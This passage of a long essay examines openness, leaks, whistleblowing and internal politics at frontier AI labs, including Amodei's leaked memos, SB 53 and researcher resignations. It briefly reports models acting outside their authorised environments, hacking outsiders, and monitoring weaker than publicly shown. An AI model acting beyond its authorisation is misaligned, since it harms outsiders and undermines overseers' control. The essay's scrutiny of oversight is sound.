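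French-Owen attributes the secrecy to outside scrutiny so intense that some Twitter users ran bots to look for signs of new features. His explanation is plausible, but this kind of secrecy can reinforce itself. After a leak, a company tells fewer people about its next decision, so more employees get company news from the press.

A stock market listing gives a lab another reason to restrict information. Anthropic's employees can now trade its shares on an open market, but the law forbids them to trade using important figures the company hasn't published. If Amodei discussed a bad quarter with the whole staff before announcing it to investors, he would be giving inside information to more than 5,000 people.

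### Amodei's post on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators" (The Decoder, *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, and Anthropic had declined Saudi money over national security concerns. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal.

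Amodei argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He called this a real downside and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He proposed accepting only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", as quoted in The American Bazaar, so that Anthropic would keep control of its own decisions.

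The leak embarrassed Anthropic but did not change its plans. About six weeks later, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, put more money into Anthropic in 2026. MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

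The post was a rather good example of openness inside a company. Employees heard an awkward reason for an unpopular decision from the chief executive himself, weeks before the Qatari investment became public. But he told them what Anthropic would do without asking them whether it should.

### Amodei's memo on OpenAI and the Pentagon

The memo that leaked in March 2026 did more damage. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the Trump administration announced that it would remove the company from all federal systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Within hours, Amodei wrote the 1,600-word memo, which went to more than 2,000 employees. In it he dismissed OpenAI's deal as "80% safety theater" and accused the administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic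 CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

He also called the public statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "straight up lies", and accused him of offering Trump "dictator-style praise". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that he called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons". After publishing the story of the memo, The Information contrasted the memo with his calm in public that week, even when a senior Pentagon official called him a liar with a "God-complex".

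That story appeared on Wednesday 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon considered it a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei was then trying to reopen negotiations. The memo also offended people who had taken Anthropic's side. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position on military use, and Nolan found that critics of the memo pointed to those letters.

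In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised the next day for the memo's tone. He said he had written it on a difficult day for the company, within a few hours of a rapid series of announcements, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He added that it was six days old and out of date. He also said Anthropic had not leaked it or asked anyone else to, because escalating the dispute was not in the company's interest. He didn't say which of his claims about OpenAI he no longer believed, so employees could not tell whether he had changed his mind or only regretted his language.

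At an illustrative rate of one leaker in 10,000 people, a memo to 2,000 people has an 18% chance of leaking. The real chance was surely much higher for a memo that insulted a rival and attacked the president's administration during a national news story. Amodei could have expected this, since the Gulf post had leaked only seven months earlier.

### Whether the candour survived

Amodei kept writing to staff after both leaks. After the Gulf post leaked, he defended speaking to staff unfiltered in his interview with Patel, and he wrote the Pentagon memo later in the month of that interview. A Washington Post article from November 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), described him leading the company through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks.

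It is harder to tell whether he is still as frank. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, wrote just after the apology that Amodei had long thought aloud on Slack and trusted employees to keep it confidential, even as Anthropic grew from a small research group into a massive company. But the leaked memo, written one angry evening, showed how risky this openness had become. According to The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo*, Amodei said it had been wrong to write something so "casual". If he took that lesson seriously, his later posts are probably more careful, and employees may learn less from them about what he thinks.

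One way to judge a leader's candour is to compare what he tells staff with what he tells the public. Amodei has told both similar things about the danger of AI. In a 2022 internal memo he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30%, and he has publicly given a 25% chance that AI turns out very badly. He was far blunter about OpenAI with staff than in public.

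Outsiders can make this comparison only when an internal message becomes public. A year without leaks might mean that employees have become more loyal, or that the chief executive has stopped writing messages they would want to leak.

The 2022 memo became public through court records, which the leak formula doesn't account for. A lawsuit can expose a message even if no reader leaks it, so limiting the audience gives little protection. Executives could protect themselves by not writing things down, but then staff would have no record of why the company made a decision.

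### Google's weekly meeting

Google faced the same conflict earlier and on a much larger scale. For about two decades it held a weekly all-staff meeting, TGIF, where employees could question the founders and, later, Sundar Pichai. In November 2019 Pichai told staff by email that the meeting would become monthly and focus on products and business strategy. He gave leaks as one reason, saying that a coordinated effort to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting had made candid discussion harder. He also said only about a quarter of employees still watched, compared with about 80% a decade earlier.

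The older attendance figure is encouraging for Anthropic because it shows that size alone doesn't explain why Google's meeting failed. Google had about 20,000 employees in 2009, nearly four times as many as Anthropic had in September 2026, and most of them took part. If one viewer in 10,000 had leaked something from each meeting, about four meetings in five would have leaked, and Google would hardly have waited until 2019 to act. Its staff must have been far more discreet than that for years.

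Growing distrust between staff and management is a better explanation. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, Google's project to build a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of the company's roughly 88,000 employees had known about it. When executives discussed the project at a TGIF that month, someone relayed their answers to a New York Times reporter, who posted them on Twitter during the meeting. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical choices about their own work. Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project.

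Pichai's complaint was fair, because executives can't think aloud in a meeting that a reporter is following live. But the employees who objected to Dragonfly had learned about it only through a leak. Cutting back the meeting made leaks less likely, but it also gave staff fewer chances to ask about similar projects.

### Protecting research and shielding decisions

A lab can restrict information to protect its security or to avoid an argument with its own staff, and managers may give the same explanation for both. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what someone could do with the information. A rival could use a leaked training method to build a better model, while someone who learns that Anthropic plans to take Qatari money could use the news to criticise the plan or try to stop it, but not to build anything.

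Google DeepMind's limits on publication are harder to classify. Google's researchers had long published their work freely, including the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and often required authors to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An embargo like this keeps useful methods from competitors for a while, and possibly from hostile states.

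Researchers also told the newspaper that the unit had become reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than rival models. Withholding such results protects Google's reputation but leaves the public less informed about the risks. The policy suggests that rules introduced to protect research can also end up being used to withhold embarrassing findings. It is not evidence that Google DeepMind hides decisions from its own staff, because both kinds of paper might still circulate freely inside the company.

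Many decisions involve some information that is dangerous to share and some that isn't. In the earlier hypothetical case of a team that wants to loosen a chemistry filter, the exact questions that got dangerous instructions out of the model belong in a restricted document. The team can still announce in an open channel that it wants to change the filter, that a researcher has objected on safety grounds and that a named person will decide on Friday. If the lab closes the entire thread because of one dangerous message, it hides the decision too.

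Most employees can't check whether a restriction is justified, because they can't see what it covers. Someone outside the team making the decision, such as a safety reviewer with access to every restricted project, has to check for them. Google seems to have lacked this safeguard for Dragonfly. The Intercept later reported that managers had shut members of its privacy and security staff out of meetings about the project, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it secret for security reasons.

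A lab could also show all employees a list of its restricted projects, with the person responsible for each and a date for reviewing whether it still needs to be secret. The lab would have to leave out the few projects whose titles would reveal too much.

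## Disagreement, formal complaints and resignations

Employees who think a decision is wrong can leave, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which describes how members respond when an organisation gets worse. People who can leave easily have less reason to complain, but their complaints carry more weight because they might leave.

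Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics just when it needs them. Loyalty slows this down, because people who feel attached to an organisation usually try to change it before leaving.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competing lab, OpenAI lost a group of internal critics. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

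### Why loyal employees may keep quiet

Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees own them only after a set time at the company. An employee with $2 million in unvested shares who thinks raising an objection carries a 2% risk of dismissal faces an expected loss of $40,000. If the share price doubles, so does the expected loss, even if the objection is just as sound. Unvested shares, which companies use to retain staff, therefore also give employees a reason to avoid trouble.

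Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit in September 2026, left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before any shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning is easier to believe because he gave up shares by leaving, whereas other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably collected theirs first.

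Belief in the mission can also discourage people from speaking out or resigning. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals may avoid criticising it in public for fear of helping them. They may also stay in a job they have come to doubt, because someone less careful might replace them.

Hirschman saw that leaving brings little relief when an organisation's actions affect everyone. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, so one who opposes the war can conclude that the worse the policy gets, the more important it is to stay. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in Lyndon Johnson's White House, wrote in 1968 that officials with doubts about Vietnam kept quiet to save their influence for a more important argument. He called this the "effectiveness trap". Someone at an AI lab who believes that AI could kill everybody has an unusually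 strong reason to think the same way.

### Arguing with the chief executive

Amol Avasare's story of the employee who criticised Amodei in Amodei's own notebook is the most specific account of open argument at Anthropic. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”*, Avasare said that such challenges build trust, but he named no decision that changed because of one. There seems to be no documented case of an argument on Slack changing a decision by Anthropic's leaders. Such cases may still exist, because plans that leaders quietly drop after staff object rarely become public. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, relayed the view that openness matters less than how responsibly a company reviews the objections it receives.

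Leaders can also get used to a critic. Thomson described Johnson greeting his aide Bill Moyers, who had doubts about the war, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers was free to object, but everyone knew in advance what he would say. A chief executive who enjoys debate may treat a persistent safety researcher the same way, without any ill will.

Google employees protested against military contracts successfully in 2018 and unsuccessfully in 2024. In 2018 about 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and employees told *Time* magazine in August that they had received no meaningful response. The Maven letter had about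 twenty times as many signatures, and some of the contract's opponents were already leaving. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees likewise signed a letter in 2023 threatening to quit unless the board brought Altman back.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. A joint letter protects its signatories, since no lab could easily punish so many at once. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission.

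This may be the best recent evidence that collective pressure from staff can change what a lab does, but it isn't conclusive, because the incidents were alarming enough to justify a pause even without a letter. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, also described a narrower measure, with the companies pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. By 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

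### Anthropic's reporting channel

An employee who doesn't want to argue in front of colleagues can make a formal report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out rules on the safeguards the company must have as its models grow more capable. Under the July 2026 version, staff can report a possible breach of these rules under their own name or anonymously.

Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. This officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so some reports are bound to concern the officer's own judgement. Anthropic must therefore offer at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

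Anthropic has to investigate promptly, write down what it finds and protect the employee from retaliation. It gives the board quarterly updates on reports, including those it could not substantiate, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a report. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

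The company also promises not to use non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of an employer, in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause must leave them free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

AIWI, which studies whistleblowing at AI companies, found that the reporting procedure, set out in a separate document, covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not yet published. Staff report through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool. According to its policy log, Anthropic (2026) added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach in early 2026. The informal route could matter a good deal, because an employee who is unsure whether something breaks the rules may not want to start an investigation to find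 out.

An employee also needs to know enough to recognise a breach. Anthropic has to share its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, just under 4% of its staff in September 2026. Employees with regular security clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

A more serious limitation is that the channel only covers broken rules. An employee who thinks a model release is reckless has nothing to report if everyone followed the procedure. Anthropic has removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally, so a researcher who thinks it should pause may be in this position. The number of reports would therefore be hard to interpret even if Anthropic published it. A year without reports could mean that nobody broke the rules, that staff didn't trust the channel, or that their concerns weren't about broken rules.

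### How the labs' written promises compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. For "speak-up culture", Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework included a whistleblower policy but no commitment not to retaliate. Most of the remaining companies scored 10% or less.

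The researchers scored "risk culture" separately, looking for commitments to make awareness of risk part of daily work. Anthropic and xAI each received 50%, behind the chip maker Nvidia at 75%, and eight of the twelve companies got 10% or less. The researchers also scored the tone set by leaders, again giving Anthropic and xAI 50%, and Google DeepMind and Meta 10%.

These scores measure what companies have written, and the researchers warn that documents may not reflect practice. xAI scored 75%, but Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer there, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post on X or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by coding ability and placed the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI considered the information confidential. xAI's framework promises protection to staff who report breaches of the framework, so it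 might not have helped him.

G42's score of 90% calls for similar caution. The company's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and a promise of anonymity may be less reassuring to employees when their employer is so close to the state's security services. Low scores can also mislead, since Google DeepMind may have seen no need to repeat Google's company-wide rules on reporting misconduct.

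### What California law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees of frontier developers legal protection when they report serious dangers. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a developer may not use a policy or contract to stop employees from making these reports, or retaliate against them afterwards. The act also lets employees who win a case recover their lawyers' fees.

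| | Anthropic's RSP | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anthropic staff | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A possible breach of the RSP | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Who can receive the report | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | A manager or colleague with the relevant authority, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
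| Who gets updates | The board, every quarter | The person who reported, every month, and officers and directors at least every quarter |

SB 53's main advantages are in the last three lines of its column. Employees can go to the attorney general without first giving the company a chance to respond. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever used it, so they can't simply leave a complaint unanswered. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive the quarterly updates. Companies must also remind covered employees of their rights in writing every year and make sure each one acknowledges the notice, according to the statute on FindLaw.

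The protection is narrow, however. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who complained that the final text covered only "certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

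The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a recruiter who stumbles on messages about a concealed test failure. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but concealing a failed test isn't always illegal. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act's rules apply only to employees with contracts under California law, which would leave out most of Google DeepMind's researchers in London. The act also doesn't cover reports to journalists or the public, so an employee who posts a warning on X can't rely on it.

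### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who leave are usually freer to speak. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* after leaving that the company had "fudged" the published test results of its Llama 4 model "a little bit". OpenAI tried to stop its former employees from speaking so openly.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested shares, which for some people were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

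Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI that power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

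OpenAI probably never took back any shares, but a threat like this can discourage criticism without being carried out. It also distorted the evidence available to outsiders. Before May 2024, they might reasonably have concluded from the small number of complaints by former OpenAI staff that most had left happy.

Anthropic had used such terms too, though apparently less widely. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether people could mention them. He said that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October, the company added a commitment on non-disparagement to the RSP.

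In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns and tolerate public criticism. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

### Three researchers who resigned

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same month as the Vox report. The team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In a post on X quoted by The American Bazaar, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

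Leike's complaint was unusually easy to check, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and now leads safety research there. Hirschman's worry fits this case well, since OpenAI lost one of its most senior internal critics to a company that already agreed with him.

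Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left early in 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. He planned to spend time on poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety. The letter is evidence that an insider felt pressure to compromise, but he did not name a decision he objected to, so readers cannot judge how serious any compromises were.

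Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, had left OpenAI the previous September. According to a report relayed by The American Bazaar, he had told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated by OpenAI's growing hesitancy to publish research critical of AI use.

Coxon's resignation post reached far more people, with over 115 million views by the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that people had said much the same before. Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

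His claims were more limited than the reaction suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on.

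Neither formal channel would have helped Coxon much. He knew of no breach of the RSP, and a general fear about the race is probably not the "specific and substantial danger" that SB 53 requires. He could have argued on Slack, and perhaps he did, but four months is a short time to change the strategy of a company with thousands of employees.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, but two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

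Two team leaders could write this under their own names weeks before the company tried to sell shares, which is much to Anthropic's credit. The four anonymous OpenAI employees of 2024 evidently did not feel as safe. But both team leaders are well-known specialists whom any lab would want to hire, so their posts are weak evidence of what a new engineer would dare to write. Staff may also consider how the company will see their public statements. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) mentions that he showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he makes clear that he spoke only for himself.

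### What outsiders can see

Outsiders hear about most disagreements only when someone resigns or talks to a reporter, and asking the company directly doesn't always help. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent Anthropic questions about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had failed to answer most of them fully (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). He particularly wanted to know how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment.

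Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were due to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later backed away from this explanation. When Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, included the letter in a list of criticisms, Amodei replied at length in public. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepted that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record. Chief executives rarely argue openly with outside critics, and this exchange was possible only because Calvin already knew about the letter.

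Independent reviewers can look for problems that outsiders haven't heard of. Under the RSP, Anthropic must have an outside organisation review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see almost all of the report, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, though not confidential details. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trustees who help oversee the company decide whether the omissions are significant enough to require a review. Employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version hides too much, so outside scrutiny depends partly on whether staff feel free to speak up.

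In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but cannot veto their reports. The six can read internal discussions that would never reach a journalist, though they can't follow everything at a company of more than 5,000 people.

That same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold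 each example, but together the omissions made the company look better than it was.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, while Anthropic said it might hold back and that a model was not safe merely because it stayed inside the company. "Many" could mean fifty people or two thousand, but these employees were worried about models much more powerful than the public ones, whereas METR's reassurance had depended on the limited abilities of Anthropic's models in July.

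## How labs try to limit internal politics

Employees argue about what their company should do, such as whether to release a model they doubt is safe, but they also lobby their leaders for things they want for themselves, such as a bigger team, a better job or more computing power. Labs say they have unusually little of this self-interested lobbying, and they credit practices ranging from shared job titles to hiring modest people. An economic theory of why people lobby inside organisations helps predict which of these practices should work and for how long.

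### Why leaders can't simply ignore lobbying

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argued that people lobby when a decision matters a lot to them and lobbying can sway it. Staff then spend time lobbying that they could have spent working, and they withhold or distort information, so leaders make worse decisions. The rules that leaders adopt to control lobbying also block some good decisions.

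An executive who promised to ignore lobbying would struggle to keep the promise, because the people a decision affects are often the ones who know most about it. The head of a training team knows better than anyone what another 10,000 chips would achieve, but also has an interest in getting them. Leaders are also tempted to change their minds later. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a company would like to motivate its staff by promising to promote whoever is most productive, but when the post falls vacant, it prefers the candidate with the best credentials. Employees expect this and work on their credentials at the expense of their jobs.

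Some of the remedies the two economists described are the opposite of what frontier labs do. Japanese firms of the time consulted their employees widely without encouraging much lobbying, because they promoted largely by seniority and paid people of the same age similar amounts, so nobody stood to gain much from any one decision. Another remedy was to limit contact between decision makers and the people their decisions affect, whereas open channels at the labs let any engineer argue with the chief executive. Colleagues can see the argument, which probably discourages crude self-promotion, but a lab that is this open and pays this well has to limit politics in other ways.

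### A simple model of lobbying

Suppose an employee spends a share *a* of working time lobbying for a decision worth *W* to them. Lobbying full-time would raise the chance of getting it by *s*, so the expected gain is *s·W·a*. The cost is *c·a²/2*, where *c* reflects how fast neglected work and irritated colleagues add up. The employee wants to make this as large as possible:

*s·W·a − c·a²/2*

Each extra hour of lobbying brings the employee the same gain but is a greater burden than the one before. The employee stops when the burden of another hour equals the gain from it, which happens at *a = sW/c*.

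With *s* = 0.2, *W* = 10 and *c* = 10, the employee does best by spending 0.2 of their working time on lobbying, or one day in five. This raises their chance of success by only four percentage points, but it is still worthwhile for them because the expected gain is 0.4 and the cost is 0.2. If a rival for the same post lobbies equally hard, their efforts cancel out and the company loses a day's work a week from each of them.

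Halving either *W* or *s* halves the time people spend on politics. The labs' remedies differ in which of the two they reduce and in how well they should keep working when conditions get worse.

| Remedy | Main effect | If growth slows | If computing power is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared title | Lowers *W* slightly | Still works | Little help, since people compete for chips |
| Promotion on ideas | Lowers *s* where ideas are easy to test | Weaker, with fewer posts to win | Weaker, since people need chips to test ideas |
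| Low-ego hiring | Lowers *W* | Mostly still works | Weaker, since modest people also want their projects to run |
| One company-wide goal | Lowers *W* if people agree how to reach it | Mostly still works | Fails if teams disagree about what serves the goal |
| More work than people | Lowers *W* | Fails | Fails for anyone whose work needs chips |

The numbers are invented, and the model counts all persuasion as waste. Leaders can't always tell an honest warning from a self-serving one, so anything that makes them harder to persuade will also make them ignore some good advice.

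### Shared titles and low egos

According to Meyer in *Mission as Management*, every technical employee at Anthropic, from the newest hire to the founding executives, has the title "member of technical staff". With no senior titles to win, employees have one less thing to lobby for. If a senior title made up 2 of the 10 units at stake in the model, abolishing it would cut lobbying from 20% of working time to 16%.

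Even with shared job titles, employees would still have most of the same things to compete for, because someone has to decide who leads a team, what people earn and whose experiment runs first. Meyer goes too far in claiming that authority at Anthropic comes from the quality of an argument and not from a person's position, since the company has a head of growth, a chief science officer and an officer who approves model releases. OpenAI also gives many of its researchers and engineers a shared title, so shared titles can't explain any difference in politics between the two companies.

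A lab without grand titles has one less thing to concede when a researcher threatens to leave. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, within days of joining Meta, Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, had threatened to return to OpenAI. Soon afterwards Meta named him chief scientist of its Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Zhao had been the lab's lead scientist from the start, so the title may only have confirmed an existing arrangement. But if other researchers believed the threat had worked, they had a reason to try the same thing.

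Labs try to hire people with low egos, partly through culture interviews. This reduces *W* because these people care less about status. Leaders can encourage the same attitude by turning down luxuries themselves, which makes luxuries less useful as a sign of rank. Vendrov, who joined Anthropic when it had about forty people, remembers the company bringing in a sushi chef one evening as a surprise. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would rather they "just served rice and beans".

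A norm against big egos also raises *c*, because colleagues think less of anyone who pushes too hard. But they may react the same way to someone who keeps raising an unwelcome safety problem. Sutter, in *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, criticises an admiring account of Anthropic in which the culture gently ejects anyone who doesn't act like a "happy worker bee". A company that did this would have little visible politics, but possibly also little dissent.

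### Informal power

Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, that removing ranks doesn't remove power. The women's liberation groups she described had rejected formal leaders but still had an informal structure, usually based on friendship, which produced elites that members hadn't chosen and couldn't remove. *In Grudging Defense of Structure* quotes her conclusion that structurelessness "becomes a way of masking power", and that the most powerful people are usually its strongest advocates, whether or not they realise they have power.

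In the model, *s* then differs from person to person. Suppose one employee in ten knows the founders well. For these insiders *s* doubles to 0.4, so they spend 40% of their time influencing decisions, though much of it may feel like socialising. Other employees don't know whom to approach, so their *s* falls to 0.05 and they spend 5% of their time this way. Average lobbying across the company falls from 20% to 8.5%. Judging by a staff survey, politics would seem to have more than halved, even though a tenth of the staff had gained far more influence than the rest.

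The absence of visible politics at a lab is hard to interpret. New employees may have stopped lobbying because decisions are fair, or because they have learned that they can't affect the decisions.

Jo Freeman wrote about small groups of volunteers, whereas frontier labs have managers, budgets and contracts. Her argument therefore applies to the parts of a lab that are deliberately informal, such as deciding which of several similar projects deserves support. She wanted groups to give named people specific tasks, hold them responsible to the group and rotate jobs so that no one came to own them. A lab could do this without bringing back grand titles, for instance by publishing who allocates chips and giving that job to someone else each year.

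### Promotion on ideas at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote on calv.info that "the best ideas do tend to win" there, and that many very capable leaders weren't good at presenting to the company or at political manoeuvring. If leaders choose by results, persuasion matters less and *s* falls.

Internal politics should be easiest to limit when a lab can test competing ideas. OpenAI, for example, had several prototypes of its coding agent that people could try. But when people disagree about whether to delay a model for safety reasons, the lab can't both delay the model and release it on time to compare the results. Leaders must then rely on judgement, which leaves more room for lobbying.

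The several prototypes also duplicated work, which a lab may have to accept to keep internal politics low. If any small group can start building without permission, nobody has to lobby for it. Groups compete later, when the company decides which version to launch and whose team will run it. OpenAI merged two teams a week after French-Owen came back from parental leave to work on the agent. He called the merger "slightly chaotic" but doesn't describe a fight, and the team launched the product seven weeks after writing the first lines of code.

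He was also impressed that when his team asked for help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two of them arrived the next day. At many companies, managers would have haggled over this for weeks. But OpenAI had made a coding agent one of its goals for 2025, so his request was easy to grant. A manager with a less favoured project might have waited much longer.

Rewarding people for their ideas causes problems of its own. French-Owen observed that researchers probably wouldn't work on a problem they considered boring or already solved. People may also compete for credit, because an idea helps someone's career only if others know whose it was.

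### One company-wide goal

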